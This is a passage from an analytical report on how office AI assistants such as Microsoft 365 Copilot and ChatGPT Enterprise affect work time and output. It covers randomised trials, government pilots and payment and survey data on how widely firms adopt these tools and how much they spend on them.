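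Experiments also encourage people to use the tool. Participants in Argentina had a tutorial and a chat window beside the task, and 84% used the tool. Alibaba's agents saw suggestions on their screens automatically, but used them in only about a fifth of chats. Someone with a Copilot licence usually has to remember to use the assistant and think of something to ask it.

Customer support and programming are convenient to study because researchers can count closed cases and finished tasks. Support desks also tend to have a queue, so an agent who closes a case sooner can start on the next one. A personnel manager or an in-house lawyer may have no queue and no obvious output to count, and time saved on a document may not lead to more work getting done. Even in programming, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that faster coding only partly turns into more finished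 software.

Finally, a task is only part of a job, so speeding up the task speeds up the whole job by less. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an AI agent, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. The researcher does what used to be 20 hours of work in eight, which is 2.5 times as fast. But that assumes the extra code needs no extra meetings. If every piece of code needs as much discussion as before, work that used to take four hours of coding and four of meetings now takes one hour of coding and four of meetings. That is five hours instead of eight, or only 1.6 times as fast.

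For most office workers the diluted gain would be far smaller. Suppose an employee spends 20% of the week on tasks that suit the assistant, uses it for half of them, and saves 25% of the time on those, about as much as the consultants did:

share of week saved = 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 2.5%

That is one hour in a 40-hour week. The 20% and the 50% are guesses, but the result is close to the 1.4 hours from the office trial. The same tool can easily save 25% in an experiment and an hour a week in an office.

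### Stronger models

All of this evidence comes from models much weaker than the models firms can buy in late 2026. Alibaba's assistant dates from 2023, and even the participants in Argentina used a model from early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

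A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some direct evidence that better models help people more. Participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Because both groups had AI, this gain is on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already added. The pilot also covered only one task, which suits AI well because a computer can measure exactly how fast a program runs.

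The newest models still have trouble with less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. These models can still save an employee time by producing a draft, but someone has to check and correct it.

Better models could raise two of the numbers in the calculation above. If an AI agent could handle tasks that fill 40% of the week and halve the time they take, and the employee still used it for only half of them, the saving would be 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 10%, or four hours a week instead of one. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the most a seat can now save, but probably a better guide to obstacles that don't depend on the model, such as a customer service agent at Alibaba needing permission to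 offer a refund.

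## Trials of office assistants in working organisations

A trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot during its first year on sale provides the best evidence on how people use an assistant in an ordinary week and what happens to the rest of their work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 employees of 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. At that time, Copilot could summarise, search and draft.

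### How the Copilot trial worked

Microsoft was then selling each firm at most 300 Copilot seats, far fewer than the number of office staff. Its marketing team recruited firms that agreed to give out at least 50 of these seats by lottery. A firm that put 150 seats into the lottery had to recruit at least 300 employees to take part. Those who won a seat could use Copilot for anything they liked, or not at all, and the others kept using their usual tools. Firms joined between September 2023 and April 2024, and the researchers followed most participants for 24 weeks after the draw.

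Dillon and colleagues measured all their outcomes using telemetry on emails, meetings and documents, collected from at least four months before each firm's lottery. They did not see what people wrote. They could measure how long people spent on email and how many documents they finished, but not whether the documents were good or whether the firm earned more.

The researchers estimated the effect of access by comparing how the working week changed after the lottery for people who won seats and for colleagues at the same firm who didn't. Some people always spend 20 hours a week on email and others always spend five. Comparing each person with their own records from before the lottery removes that difference and makes the estimate more precise.

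In the May 2025 version of the paper, a regular user is someone who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks after the lottery. Access cut email time by 1.29 hours a week, and regular use cut it by an estimated 3.56 hours. The ratio of these estimates implies that winning a seat raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. Some employees who lost the lottery got a seat anyway, which slightly narrowed the gap in regular use between winners and losers. People in both groups may also have used ChatGPT, so the trial measures the effect of adding a Copilot seat to any other tools they had.

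Dillon and colleagues disclose that three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time. The company reviewed the paper for privacy but left the results to the researchers, and some are unflattering. For example, Copilot made no difference to meeting time, although people used it in meetings more than anywhere else. Recruitment is a bigger worry than bias in the analysis, because firms that sign up through a supplier's marketing team are probably keener on the product than the average buyer.

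### What changed in the working week

The table gives the main results from May 2025. The ranges come from the paper's standard errors and show which effects of access fit the data.

| Outcome, per person | Before the trial | Effect of access | Plausible range for access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −1.7 to −0.9 | −3.6 hours |
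| Email outside the working day, per week | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.4 to −0.2 | −0.8 hours |
| Uninterrupted time per week | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +1.0 to +1.9 | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations replied to per week | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 to +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | 0.0 to +0.2 | +0.2 hours |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.08 | +0.07 |
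| Days to complete a shared document | 12.0 | −1.7 | −3.0 to −0.4 | −3.0 |
| Days to complete a document written alone | 6.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 to +0.7 | 0.0 |

People with seats spent less time on email but answered as many conversations as before. They opened about seven fewer emails a week out of 158, perhaps because they could read a summary of a long exchange instead. The time saving appeared in the first month and lasted through the trial.

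Nearly a quarter of the email time saved (0.3 of 1.3 hours) fell outside people's normal working day. This benefits employees who used to answer emails in the evening, but it doesn't give the firm more working hours unless it would have paid them for that time.

Uninterrupted time means blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any activity in Outlook. This is nearly the inverse of the email measure, so adding the two to get a saving of 2.7 hours would count much of the same time twice. Uninterrupted time rose by more than email time fell during the working day because people also grouped their email together. Replacing two free spells of 20 minutes with one of 40, for example, adds 40 minutes of uninterrupted time even if time spent on email stays the same.

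Neither meeting time nor the number of documents completed changed significantly, but the estimate for meetings is much more precise. Any drop in meeting time was almost certainly less than two minutes a week. The effect on documents is far less certain, partly because only 2,525 participants used Word regularly enough to include. Access could have changed the number they completed by anything from a 2% decrease to a 10% increase.

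That range is too wide to show whether the saved time became output. Someone who saves 1.3 hours in a 40-hour week, and works at the usual pace in that time, would produce about 3% more. The trial could not distinguish a 3% increase in documents from no increase. Documents are also only part of most jobs. Even the regular Word users spent only 1.6 hours a week in Word. The figures would not have captured a call to a customer or an hour in the firm's sales database.

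The clearest gain in document work was that people finished shared documents sooner. A document counts as complete once people have made 90% of the edits it will ever get. Access cut the time to complete a shared document by 1.7 days out of 12, or 14%, but did not change the time for documents written alone. These are calendar days, so people may not have spent fewer hours writing, though getting a report almost two days earlier may still be useful to the person waiting for it. People with access also completed slightly more shared documents, about one extra per person every 83 weeks.

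An earlier analysis of the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), gave more favourable results. It appeared in January, covered 56 of the firms, and found that people with seats were each the main author of 5% more Word documents and finished documents 6% sooner. Both results were statistically significant. The May version estimates a similar increase in completed documents, but with a standard error nearly three times as large. The January calculation treated each employee's weeks as separate from those of their colleagues. The May one allowed for the fact that people in one firm share deadlines, reorganisations and quiet seasons, so 100 employees of one firm provide less information than 100 employees of different firms. The May method is better, and under it the increase in documents is no longer statistically significant.

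### How much email time people really saved

The 1.3 hours may overstate the saving because of how the researchers calculate time on email from Outlook activity. They group emails into sessions. A session starts when someone opens an email and continues as long as that person opens another within 15 minutes.

If an analyst reads an email from 9:00 to 9:02, works on a spreadsheet, and reads another email from 9:12 to 9:14, the telemetry records 14 minutes of email because it counts the gap. If a Copilot summary makes the second email unnecessary, recorded email time falls by 12 minutes, although the analyst saved only two. But the gaps between emails often contain real email work, such as writing a reply, so a measure that ignored them would miss some of Copilot's effect.

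The January analysis used such a narrow measure, counting only the time people had an email open for reading, which came to less than three hours a week instead of nearly 12. On that measure, access saved 12 minutes a week, and people who used Copilot in a given week saved 31 minutes. If both analyses are sound, access saved the average person between 12 minutes and 1.3 hours of email work a week, depending on how much of the time between emails was spent on email.

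If a seat costs $30 a month and an employee's time is worth $50 an hour, a seat that saves 12 minutes a week pays for itself only when about two-thirds of that time becomes output, compared with about a tenth if it saves 1.3 hours. Neither estimate includes time saved outside email. People may well have saved some by not taking notes in meetings or not hunting for old files, which the trial didn't measure.

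Managers and other staff seem to have saved time in different ways. At firms that supplied job titles, managers with seats opened about ten fewer emails a week, while non-managers with seats opened five fewer and spent about 5% less time on each. Non-managers also replied 44 minutes sooner on average, while managers replied no faster. With these smaller samples, the fall in total reading time could have been due to chance in both groups.

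The estimated effect of use has changed much more between versions of the paper than the estimated effect of access. In an April 2025 summary, Dillon and colleagues estimated 1.4 hours a week for access and 3 hours for use. A month later, their estimates were 1.3 and 3.6 hours. In a revised version, which had replaced the May one in the paper's public listing by February 2026, they estimated the effect of use at 2 hours.

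Most of the drop from 3.6 to 2 comes from changing the definition of a user. The revision counts everyone who used Copilot in the second half of the trial, about 80% of the people with seats, rather than only those who used it in at least half the weeks. The May method attributes the whole saving to regular users, which implies that someone who used Copilot in 40% of weeks saved nothing.

If 100 people with seats together save 129 hours a week and 36 regular users account for all of it, each regular user saves 3.6 hours. If another 40 people use Copilot occasionally and save an hour each, the regular users save the remaining 89 hours, or 2.5 hours each. The 3.6 hours is therefore an upper limit for regular users, provided that occasional use doesn't waste time. Two hours is a better guide to what an ordinary user saved. It also fits the earlier figures: if 80% of people with seats and 10%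 of the others used Copilot, a saving of 1.4 hours from having access implies a saving of two hours from using it (1.4 ÷ 0.7).

The effect of access, the figure a buyer needs, has stayed between 1.3 and 1.4 hours since the researchers adopted the broader measure of email time.

### Who used their seats

Over 90% of the people who won a Copilot seat in the lottery tried it at least once, but far fewer used it regularly. The average person used it at least once in 41% of weeks, and only 1.6% used it every week. The share of people using it peaked at 55% just after the lottery, when Copilot was new and some firms were running introductory sessions, and then settled at about 37% for the last two months.

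Use of Copilot varied widely between firms. Employees with seats used it in 6.3% of weeks, or about one week in 16, at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% of weeks at the firm with the highest. At today's price of $360 per seat a year, the low-use firm would pay about $110 for each week that a seat was used, and the high-use firm about $9.

Dillon and colleagues found that the firm someone worked for explained 26% of the variation in people's use of the assistant. Habits before the trial, such as how many emails people read and how long they spent in meetings, explained 12%, and industry explained less than 5%. Average use ranged from 27% of weeks in construction and manufacturing to 48% in telecommunications, a narrow range compared with that between individual firms. The large number of firms doesn't account for the firm result, because sorting people into 66 random groups would explain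 less than 2% of the variation.

Good managers and good training may lead people to use Copilot, but the trial didn't record what any firm did about either. Some firms recruited participants from a single department and others from across the company, so the "firm effect" may partly reflect differences between departments, such as sales and legal. Firms also joined at different times, when Copilot was at different stages. Industry and starting month together explained 11% of the variation, compared with under 5% for industry alone.

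About 70% of the variation in use remained unexplained after accounting for the firm, workers' earlier habits and their colleagues' licences. Two people in the same company with similar inboxes often used the tool very differently.

It isn't clear whether these usage rates are high or low for their time. The firms were early enthusiasts, which would push use up. But most firms didn't enter their highest-priority staff in a lottery with only a 50% chance of a seat, and they could give seats outside the lottery to anyone they chose. The keenest users may therefore have been outside the trial.

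### Did people change only what they could change alone?

Dillon and colleagues attribute the pattern of results, in which people saved time on email but did not change the rest of their work, to the need for coordination. People can reorganise their own inboxes, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree, and becoming the lead author on more reports requires a change in who does what. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence, and in 2023 hardly any companies had a plan for reorganising work around AI.

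The explanation is plausible, but the trial gives it only mixed support. If it is right, giving seats to whole departments should have a larger effect than scattering them across the firm.

The main rival explanation is that Copilot makes meetings more useful, so people hold more of them or use them for work they used to do by email, which cancels out any time saved. That should have changed the mix of meetings, but the mix mostly stayed the same. There was a small rise in large meetings, almost entirely in the first month, when firms were probably training people to use Copilot. The January analysis found some firms where meeting time fell significantly and about as many where it rose, but with 56 firms, a couple of such results in each direction would turn up by chance.

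Another, simpler reason may be that Copilot mainly summarises meetings, which spares people from taking notes but doesn't shorten the meeting. To save an hour, someone has to skip the meeting and read the summary. Employees could often do that without asking anyone when a meeting is large and they only listen, so if coordination were the main obstacle, we might expect some people to have tried it. But people with seats attended about one extra meeting every five weeks, and the share of meetings they joined late or left early was only half a percentage point higher. They may, however, have felt that they needed permission to stay away.

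The results for shared documents are also hard to explain with the coordination account. The whole gain was in documents with several authors, but if individual work is the easiest to change, documents written alone should have sped up most. Dillon and colleagues suggest that shared documents take longer, which leaves more time to save, and that people were happier to let Copilot keep track of their colleagues' edits than to let it write for them. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were suggested after the result was known, and they amount to the claim that Copilot helped with coordination.

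The most direct test compares people by the share of their close colleagues who had a seat. The researchers split participants at the median, about 12%.

| Effect of access | More colleagues with seats | Fewer colleagues with seats |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | −1.4 hours | −1.2 hours |
| Time in Teams meetings per week | 0.0 hours | +0.1 hours |
| Time to complete a shared document | −2.3 days | −0.8 days |

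All three differences are in the direction the coordination account predicts, but none is statistically significant. The test is also weak because, even in the group with more colleagues who had seats, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one, and many people had just one or two close colleagues with seats. Teams may need most of their members on Copilot before they will drop a meeting, and almost nobody in this trial was in a team with that many users.

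Usage patterns offer some indirect support. Copilot users relied more on the Outlook version at firms where few people used Copilot, and more on the Teams version at firms where many did. We'd expect this if the meeting features become more useful as colleagues adopt them, but also if firms with a lot of meetings had more use for Copilot. Consistent with the second explanation, people who spent more time in meetings before the trial went on to use Copilot more.

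Randomly assigning subscriptions to whole teams would be a much better test than randomly assigning them to individuals. Everyone in half of a firm's teams would get a subscription, and no one in the other half would. Researchers would then check whether meetings got shorter and teams divided work differently, as well as whether people handled email faster.

### Trials in government

Governments have run larger trials, but with weaker measurements. The UK government's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) describes a trial from late 2024 in 12 organisations, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. About 20,000 civil servants had Copilot for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

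That comes to 2.2 hours over a five-day week, against 1.3 hours in the Copilot trial. The British figure covers every kind of task, while the other covers only email, so it could reasonably be higher. It is also based on users' own estimates, as Microsoft acknowledges in its summary, and there was no comparison group to show how long the same work would have taken without Copilot. The departments also supported their staff with workshops, videos, tip sheets and community sessions, so even an accurate figure might not apply to a firm that just switches the product on.

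Copilot users can greatly overestimate how much time it saves them. In an experiment by Microsoft (2024), users estimated that it had saved them 36 minutes, but a comparison with people working without it showed a saving of 12 minutes. If the civil servants overestimated by the same factor, their reported saving of 26 minutes a day would really be about nine, or 43 minutes a week. There's no strong reason to expect the same factor, because the experiment used set tasks and the civil servants were looking back over months of work. But an error large enough to change the case for buying Copilot is quite possible.

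Self-reports also vary with the people asked. In a survey of Copilot's earliest users, Microsoft found an average reported saving of 14 minutes a day, little more than half the British figure. About a fifth of those users said they saved more than 30 minutes a day. Of that group, 53% said they used the time for focused work and 16% for more meetings, the next most common answer. Averages like these depend heavily on who replies. For example, if 40% of licence holders answer a survey and report saving 26 minutes, but the rest save 10, the true average is about 16.

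The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the British trial, gave out about 1,000 Copilot licences, mostly to volunteers, from October to December 2024 and published its own evaluation in 2025. Most users were satisfied and said that Copilot saved them time, especially on writing and summarising, but the evaluators found no firm evidence that the time savings had raised productivity.

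The evaluation doesn't show that productivity stayed flat, because measuring productivity was not a main aim and the evaluators collected little data on it. Their observations of a small number of people doing set tasks with and without Copilot are more informative. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and made more mistakes, although users in the same pilot had reported saving time on data analysis. With so few people, the size of these differences means little, but the Excel result is a reason not to add up the savings users report for each task.

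The Australian government ran a similar trial from January to June 2024, with several thousand staff in more than 50 agencies. Participants estimated that Copilot saved them up to an hour on tasks such as summarising information and writing first drafts. But only about a third used it every day, so that figure reflects good days and suitable tasks, not an average across all users. About 40% said they had shifted time to more valuable work. As in Britain, participants reported these benefits themselves.

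Australia's Treasury separately evaluated Copilot with 218 staff over 14 weeks in 2024, surveying them before and after. Staff used Copilot less than they had expected, most of them no more than two or three times a week, and found it useful for fewer kinds of task than they had hoped. They valued it mainly for basic work such as summarising documents and writing up meetings.

These government results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Users in Britain and Australia mostly liked Copilot and thought it saved them time when working with text, which is consistent with the measured fall in time spent on email at the 66 firms. The figures differ because the evaluators asked different questions. The British figure averages users' estimates over a whole day, the Australian figure of an hour applies to particular tasks, and the Department for Business and Trade asked whether people had produced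 more with the time they saved. None of the evaluators could say that they had, and neither could the researchers who studied the 66 firms, although their measurements were much better.

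## Payment and usage records: who buys seats and who uses them

The firms in the Copilot trial had already decided to buy seats. Researchers use payment data, usage records and surveys to find out how many other firms have bought them and how much their staff use them. These sources measure four things that are easy to confuse: how many firms pay for AI, how many employees have seats, how many use an assistant in a given week, and how much they do with it. A firm of 500 people counts as paying for AI whether it has a single $20 subscription or all 500 have seats and use them daily, but there is no reason to expect the single subscription to affect the firm's results.

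### Why estimates of firm adoption differ so much

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys whose estimates of US AI adoption at the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The Census Bureau's survey of firms, conducted every two weeks, found that 18% of firms used AI. The Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives found that 78% of workers were at firms that used it. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, in their jobs.

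Payment records offer another measure of adoption. Ramp, which supplies firms with company cards and bill-payment software, can see what its customers buy. The share of them paying for AI was 50.4% in March 2026 (Ramp, *Business Spending Report Spring 2026*, 2026) and 56.8% in October (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). The newest Census figure below comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

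| Measure | Date | Share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | Businesses without employees; use that the person answering doesn't know about |
| US workers whose firm uses any AI (executive survey) | November 2025 | 78% | How many of those workers have access |
| US workers whose firm uses language models (executive survey) | November 2025 | 54% | The same |
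| US workers who use generative AI in their job (survey of individuals) | November 2025 | 41% | Who pays for the tool |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | October 2026 | 56.8% | Firms that don't use Ramp; free tools; AI built into other software |

Part of the gap between 18% and 78% arises because one survey counts firms and the other counts workers. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 910, and only the big one uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. The US economy is less extreme, but firms with fewer than 50 employees still make up 95% of all firms and employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI more.

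The Census data suggest that such differences in sampling and counting are not the main reason the estimates disagree, though Allen thinks they probably are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the Census result for November 2025 to January 2026 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, so weighting closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Firm size can't explain the rest either. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and found that only 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI.

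The remaining difference must come from the questions and the people who answer them. The Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it also asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and Allen suspects that some respondents still think of substantial uses and ignore a few ChatGPT queries. About a tenth say they don't know. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Their 78% also includes older kinds of AI, so the 54% for language models is more relevant to a buyer of assistants.

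The Census figure probably misses a lot of informal use. It puts only 32% of workers at firms where anybody used AI, yet in November 2025, 35% of US workers said they had used generative AI for work in the previous week. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same workforce, but many employees seem to use assistants without their firm reporting it, some of them through personal accounts.

Other surveys give high figures for similar reasons. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The consultancy McKinsey found nearly nine in ten organisations using it in mid-2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of whom worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey's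 figure barely covers small firms, which make up the majority of firms.

Ramp's index measures the share of its own customers that pay for AI. Ramp describes it as the share of US businesses that do, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) repeats that description. Ramp calls its customers more "tech-forward" than typical businesses, and its *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports 80% adoption among those backed by venture capital.

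Ramp's data include too many technology firms, and its manufacturers must be unusual too, unless a great many firms pay for AI and don't use it. In March 2026, 52% of Ramp's manufacturers paid for AI, whereas Allen's figures imply that about 12% of US manufacturers in the Census survey used it at the end of 2025.

As Ramp argues, its index probably understates adoption among its own customers, because it doesn't count free tools or employees' personal accounts. But the index also leaves out firms that don't use Ramp, which biases it upward as an estimate for all American businesses, and this bias could easily be larger.

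Trends within each source are more trustworthy than comparisons between sources, but they too have breaks where a source changed its questions or methods. When the Census Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" in November 2025, reported use in manufacturing more than doubled. Following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, which may shift the answers again. Ramp changed how it tracks suppliers in June 2026, so some of the rise from 50.4% to 56.8% may come from better tracking.

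### Copilot seats and weekly use

Firm adoption rates don't show how many employees have a seat. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July 2026 that Copilot had over 30 million paid seats, and that it had added more than twice as many in the latest quarter as in the quarter before.

*Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in October. On those figures, about 6% of people with Microsoft's office programs also have Copilot. The true share is probably a little higher, because Microsoft will have sold more Copilot seats since July. It is higher still among office workers, because the 470 million seats include frontline workers, such as shop and hospital staff, who may rarely write a document. If frontline workers held a third of the seats, nearly 10% of the other users would have Copilot.

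Much of Microsoft's recent growth comes from very large purchases. NHS England is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and the bank HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats rose more than sevenfold in a year. Microsoft has also sold millions of seats in E7, a bundle that combines Copilot with security and management software. Buyers who once gave seats to volunteers are now giving them to everyone, including people who would never have asked for one. On its own, this would lower the share of seats in use.

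In the 2023–24 trial, about 37% of people with seats used Copilot in a typical week once the novelty had worn off. Microsoft's account of 2026 is much more positive. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and that "average weekly engagement is on par with Outlook and Teams."

Nadella didn't define "engagement" or say how many people use Copilot each week. He can hardly have meant time spent, because people in the trial spent nearly 12 hours a week on email. He might have meant that people who use Copilot open it on as many days as they open Outlook, which would exclude everyone who doesn't use it.

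Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. It says that new customers now reach this level within days, compared with months a year earlier. But a person who uses Copilot once a month counts as active. If 80% of employees each opened it in one week out of four, only 20% would be active in an average week, well below the level in the trial. The trial also found a burst of activity in the first days, before use declined. Microsoft's figures therefore make it likely that use has grown, but they don't show how many of the 30 million seats are active each week.

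Surveys of workers are more informative about regular use, though they cover free tools as well as paid seats. According to Allen, 12% of US workers used generative AI for their job every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. They made up about a third of those who used it at all that week. Executives, who often urge staff to use AI, averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week in Yotzov and colleagues' survey.

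### What ChatGPT Enterprise records show

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses account data from January 2024 to March 2026 to describe who uses ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's largest business plan, and for what. It does not estimate an effect on productivity. Three of the researchers work at OpenAI, and the other two are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors.

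The researchers measured use in output tokens, the tokens that ChatGPT writes. Customers' output tokens grew roughly sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, they grew nearly fourfold. If the June total is 1, existing customers went from 1 to about 4 and new customers added about 3, so about half of the growth came from firms that already had the product.

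Sevenfold growth in tokens may overstate the growth in users or finished work, because a newer model may write longer answers to the same questions. Use accelerated among old and new customers at the same time in early 2026, which Chatterji and colleagues take as a sign of a common cause. That cause could be a change in the product, such as better models or longer replies. If the growth had come from firms slowly learning what to do with their seats, customers who joined in different years should have sped up at different times.

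The study also compares US public companies that had ChatGPT Enterprise with those that didn't. In 2024 the median adopter had 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had 424. The median adopter also had more than ten times the revenue. Even within the same industry, companies in the top 5% by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely to adopt. But large adopters used the product less per employee than small ones, so a large firm's purchase may reach only part of its staff.

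Adopters tended to have higher revenue per employee before they adopted. A company with 2.7 times the revenue per employee of another was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have ChatGPT Enterprise, after allowing for size and industry. That difference is sizeable given that only about 3% of the companies in the data count as adopters. The share is this low because the researchers used a random sample of OpenAI's public customers to protect commercial information. Adopters had also invested more in research and in sales, general and administrative spending, which economists use as a rough sign of organisational know-how.

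Firms with seats will therefore earn more per employee than firms without them in any comparison made today, even if the seats do nothing. But some of the "non-adopters" probably use Claude, Copilot or personal ChatGPT accounts, which would hide part of any real difference.

Use within firms extends well beyond programmers. Six months after a typical organisation joined, engineers and other technical staff were about 11% of its weekly users, and executives, founders and partners were 9%. More than half of users wrote or edited documentation in a given week. Early-career workers and trainees used the product most heavily, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer.

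This doesn't show that junior staff are more likely to use the tool, because early-career workers made up only 7% of weekly users and the number each firm employs is unknown. Those who use it may send more messages because they ask more small questions, whereas a director might send one long request. Still, the pattern fits the experiments in which less experienced people gained most from an assistant.

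Chatterji and colleagues leave out ChatGPT Business, personal accounts and other suppliers' products, and their financial comparison covers only public companies. They cite a 2026 study of Copilot in which Counts and colleagues used Microsoft's telemetry to document how the mix of tasks varies by occupation and industry.

### How far work has moved to agents

Seats now include agents, but up to March 2026 nearly all the text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced came from chat and similar tools, and little came from Codex, OpenAI's agent. Johnston and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's records to follow the shift from chat to agents across roles and levels of seniority. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using metered credits, which pay for agents, grew more than 75% in the three months to September 2026. Microsoft introduced metering for Cowork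 only in July, so this growth may have started from a small base.

Stevens (2026) concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. If agents were working around the clock, firms would use AI at weekends too. Sunday's share of use would be 14.3% if use were spread evenly over the week. In Ramp's records, Sunday's share of business token use was 9.8% in late 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The later figure is almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions.

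There is good evidence that firms are not running software factories day and night, but weaker evidence on whether people supervise the agents. An agent that answers customers' questions unsupervised will be busiest when customers ask the most, and an agent that an engineer starts on Tuesday may work for hours without anyone watching. The Sunday share could also have fallen because ordinary offices were catching up with start-ups whose founders work weekends. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how long agents run between human instructions, which can't be worked out from the day of the week.

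Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, so most of that money wasn't going on everyday office work. Customer service and support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, which Kharazian thinks may come from firms building chatbots for customers. Such chatbots can raise a firm's AI bill even if no more of its employees use an assistant.

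### What firms spend per employee

Spending per employee is a rough measure of how intensively firms use AI. Among Ramp's customers in October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, the top 10% spent $801, and the top 1% spent about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and most of them are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services.

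The median amount would buy a $20 seat for about four-fifths of the staff, or a $30 Copilot seat for just over half. It could instead pay for one in ten employees to use $163 worth of agents each, with nothing left for the rest.

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports the same skew in a March 2026 survey of executives for the Atlanta Fed. Firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. But more than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800.

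The average gives larger employers more weight. The researchers also capped the most extreme answers; without the cap, the average would have been $3,108. The totals include hardware, training and technical support as well as subscriptions, and they vary by industry. Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900.

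Ramp's median works out to $196 per employee per year, close to the Atlanta Fed's $200. The match may be partly luck, because the two sources count different costs and different firms. Still, these figures and the median budgets of $258 and $357 that Baslandze and colleagues found among financial executives suggest that a typical firm spends less on AI per employee than the $360 annual price of one Copilot seat.

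Spending and use can also move in different directions. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the average price firms paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68. A firm whose bill stayed the same could have used about 70% more tokens (1.15 ÷ 0.68 = 1.69). Falling spending is therefore weak evidence that a firm has lost interest.

### Is adoption slow?

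Workers have taken up generative AI quickly compared with earlier technologies. US government surveys found that about a quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and about 37% did in 1989. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI. The comparison favors AI because employers had to buy each computer, while anyone who already had a computer could use an AI assistant for free.

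Paid seats are a fairer comparison with computers because firms have to pay for both. Copilot has reached only about 6% of Microsoft 365 seats after nearly three years on sale. That looks slow compared with computers, but the figure covers only one product, and many firms have bought ChatGPT or Claude instead. No source gives the share of all workers with a paid seat of any kind, so we can't tell whether paid seats are spreading more slowly than computers did.

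Firms have also adopted AI faster than they expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it. But in the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 57% of adopters used AI in only three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

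Adoption looks slow mainly when compared with what sellers and enthusiasts have promised. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's index rose by one point in October. At that pace, it would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%, even among Ramp's customers, who are unusually keen on technology.

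## What executives and workers report

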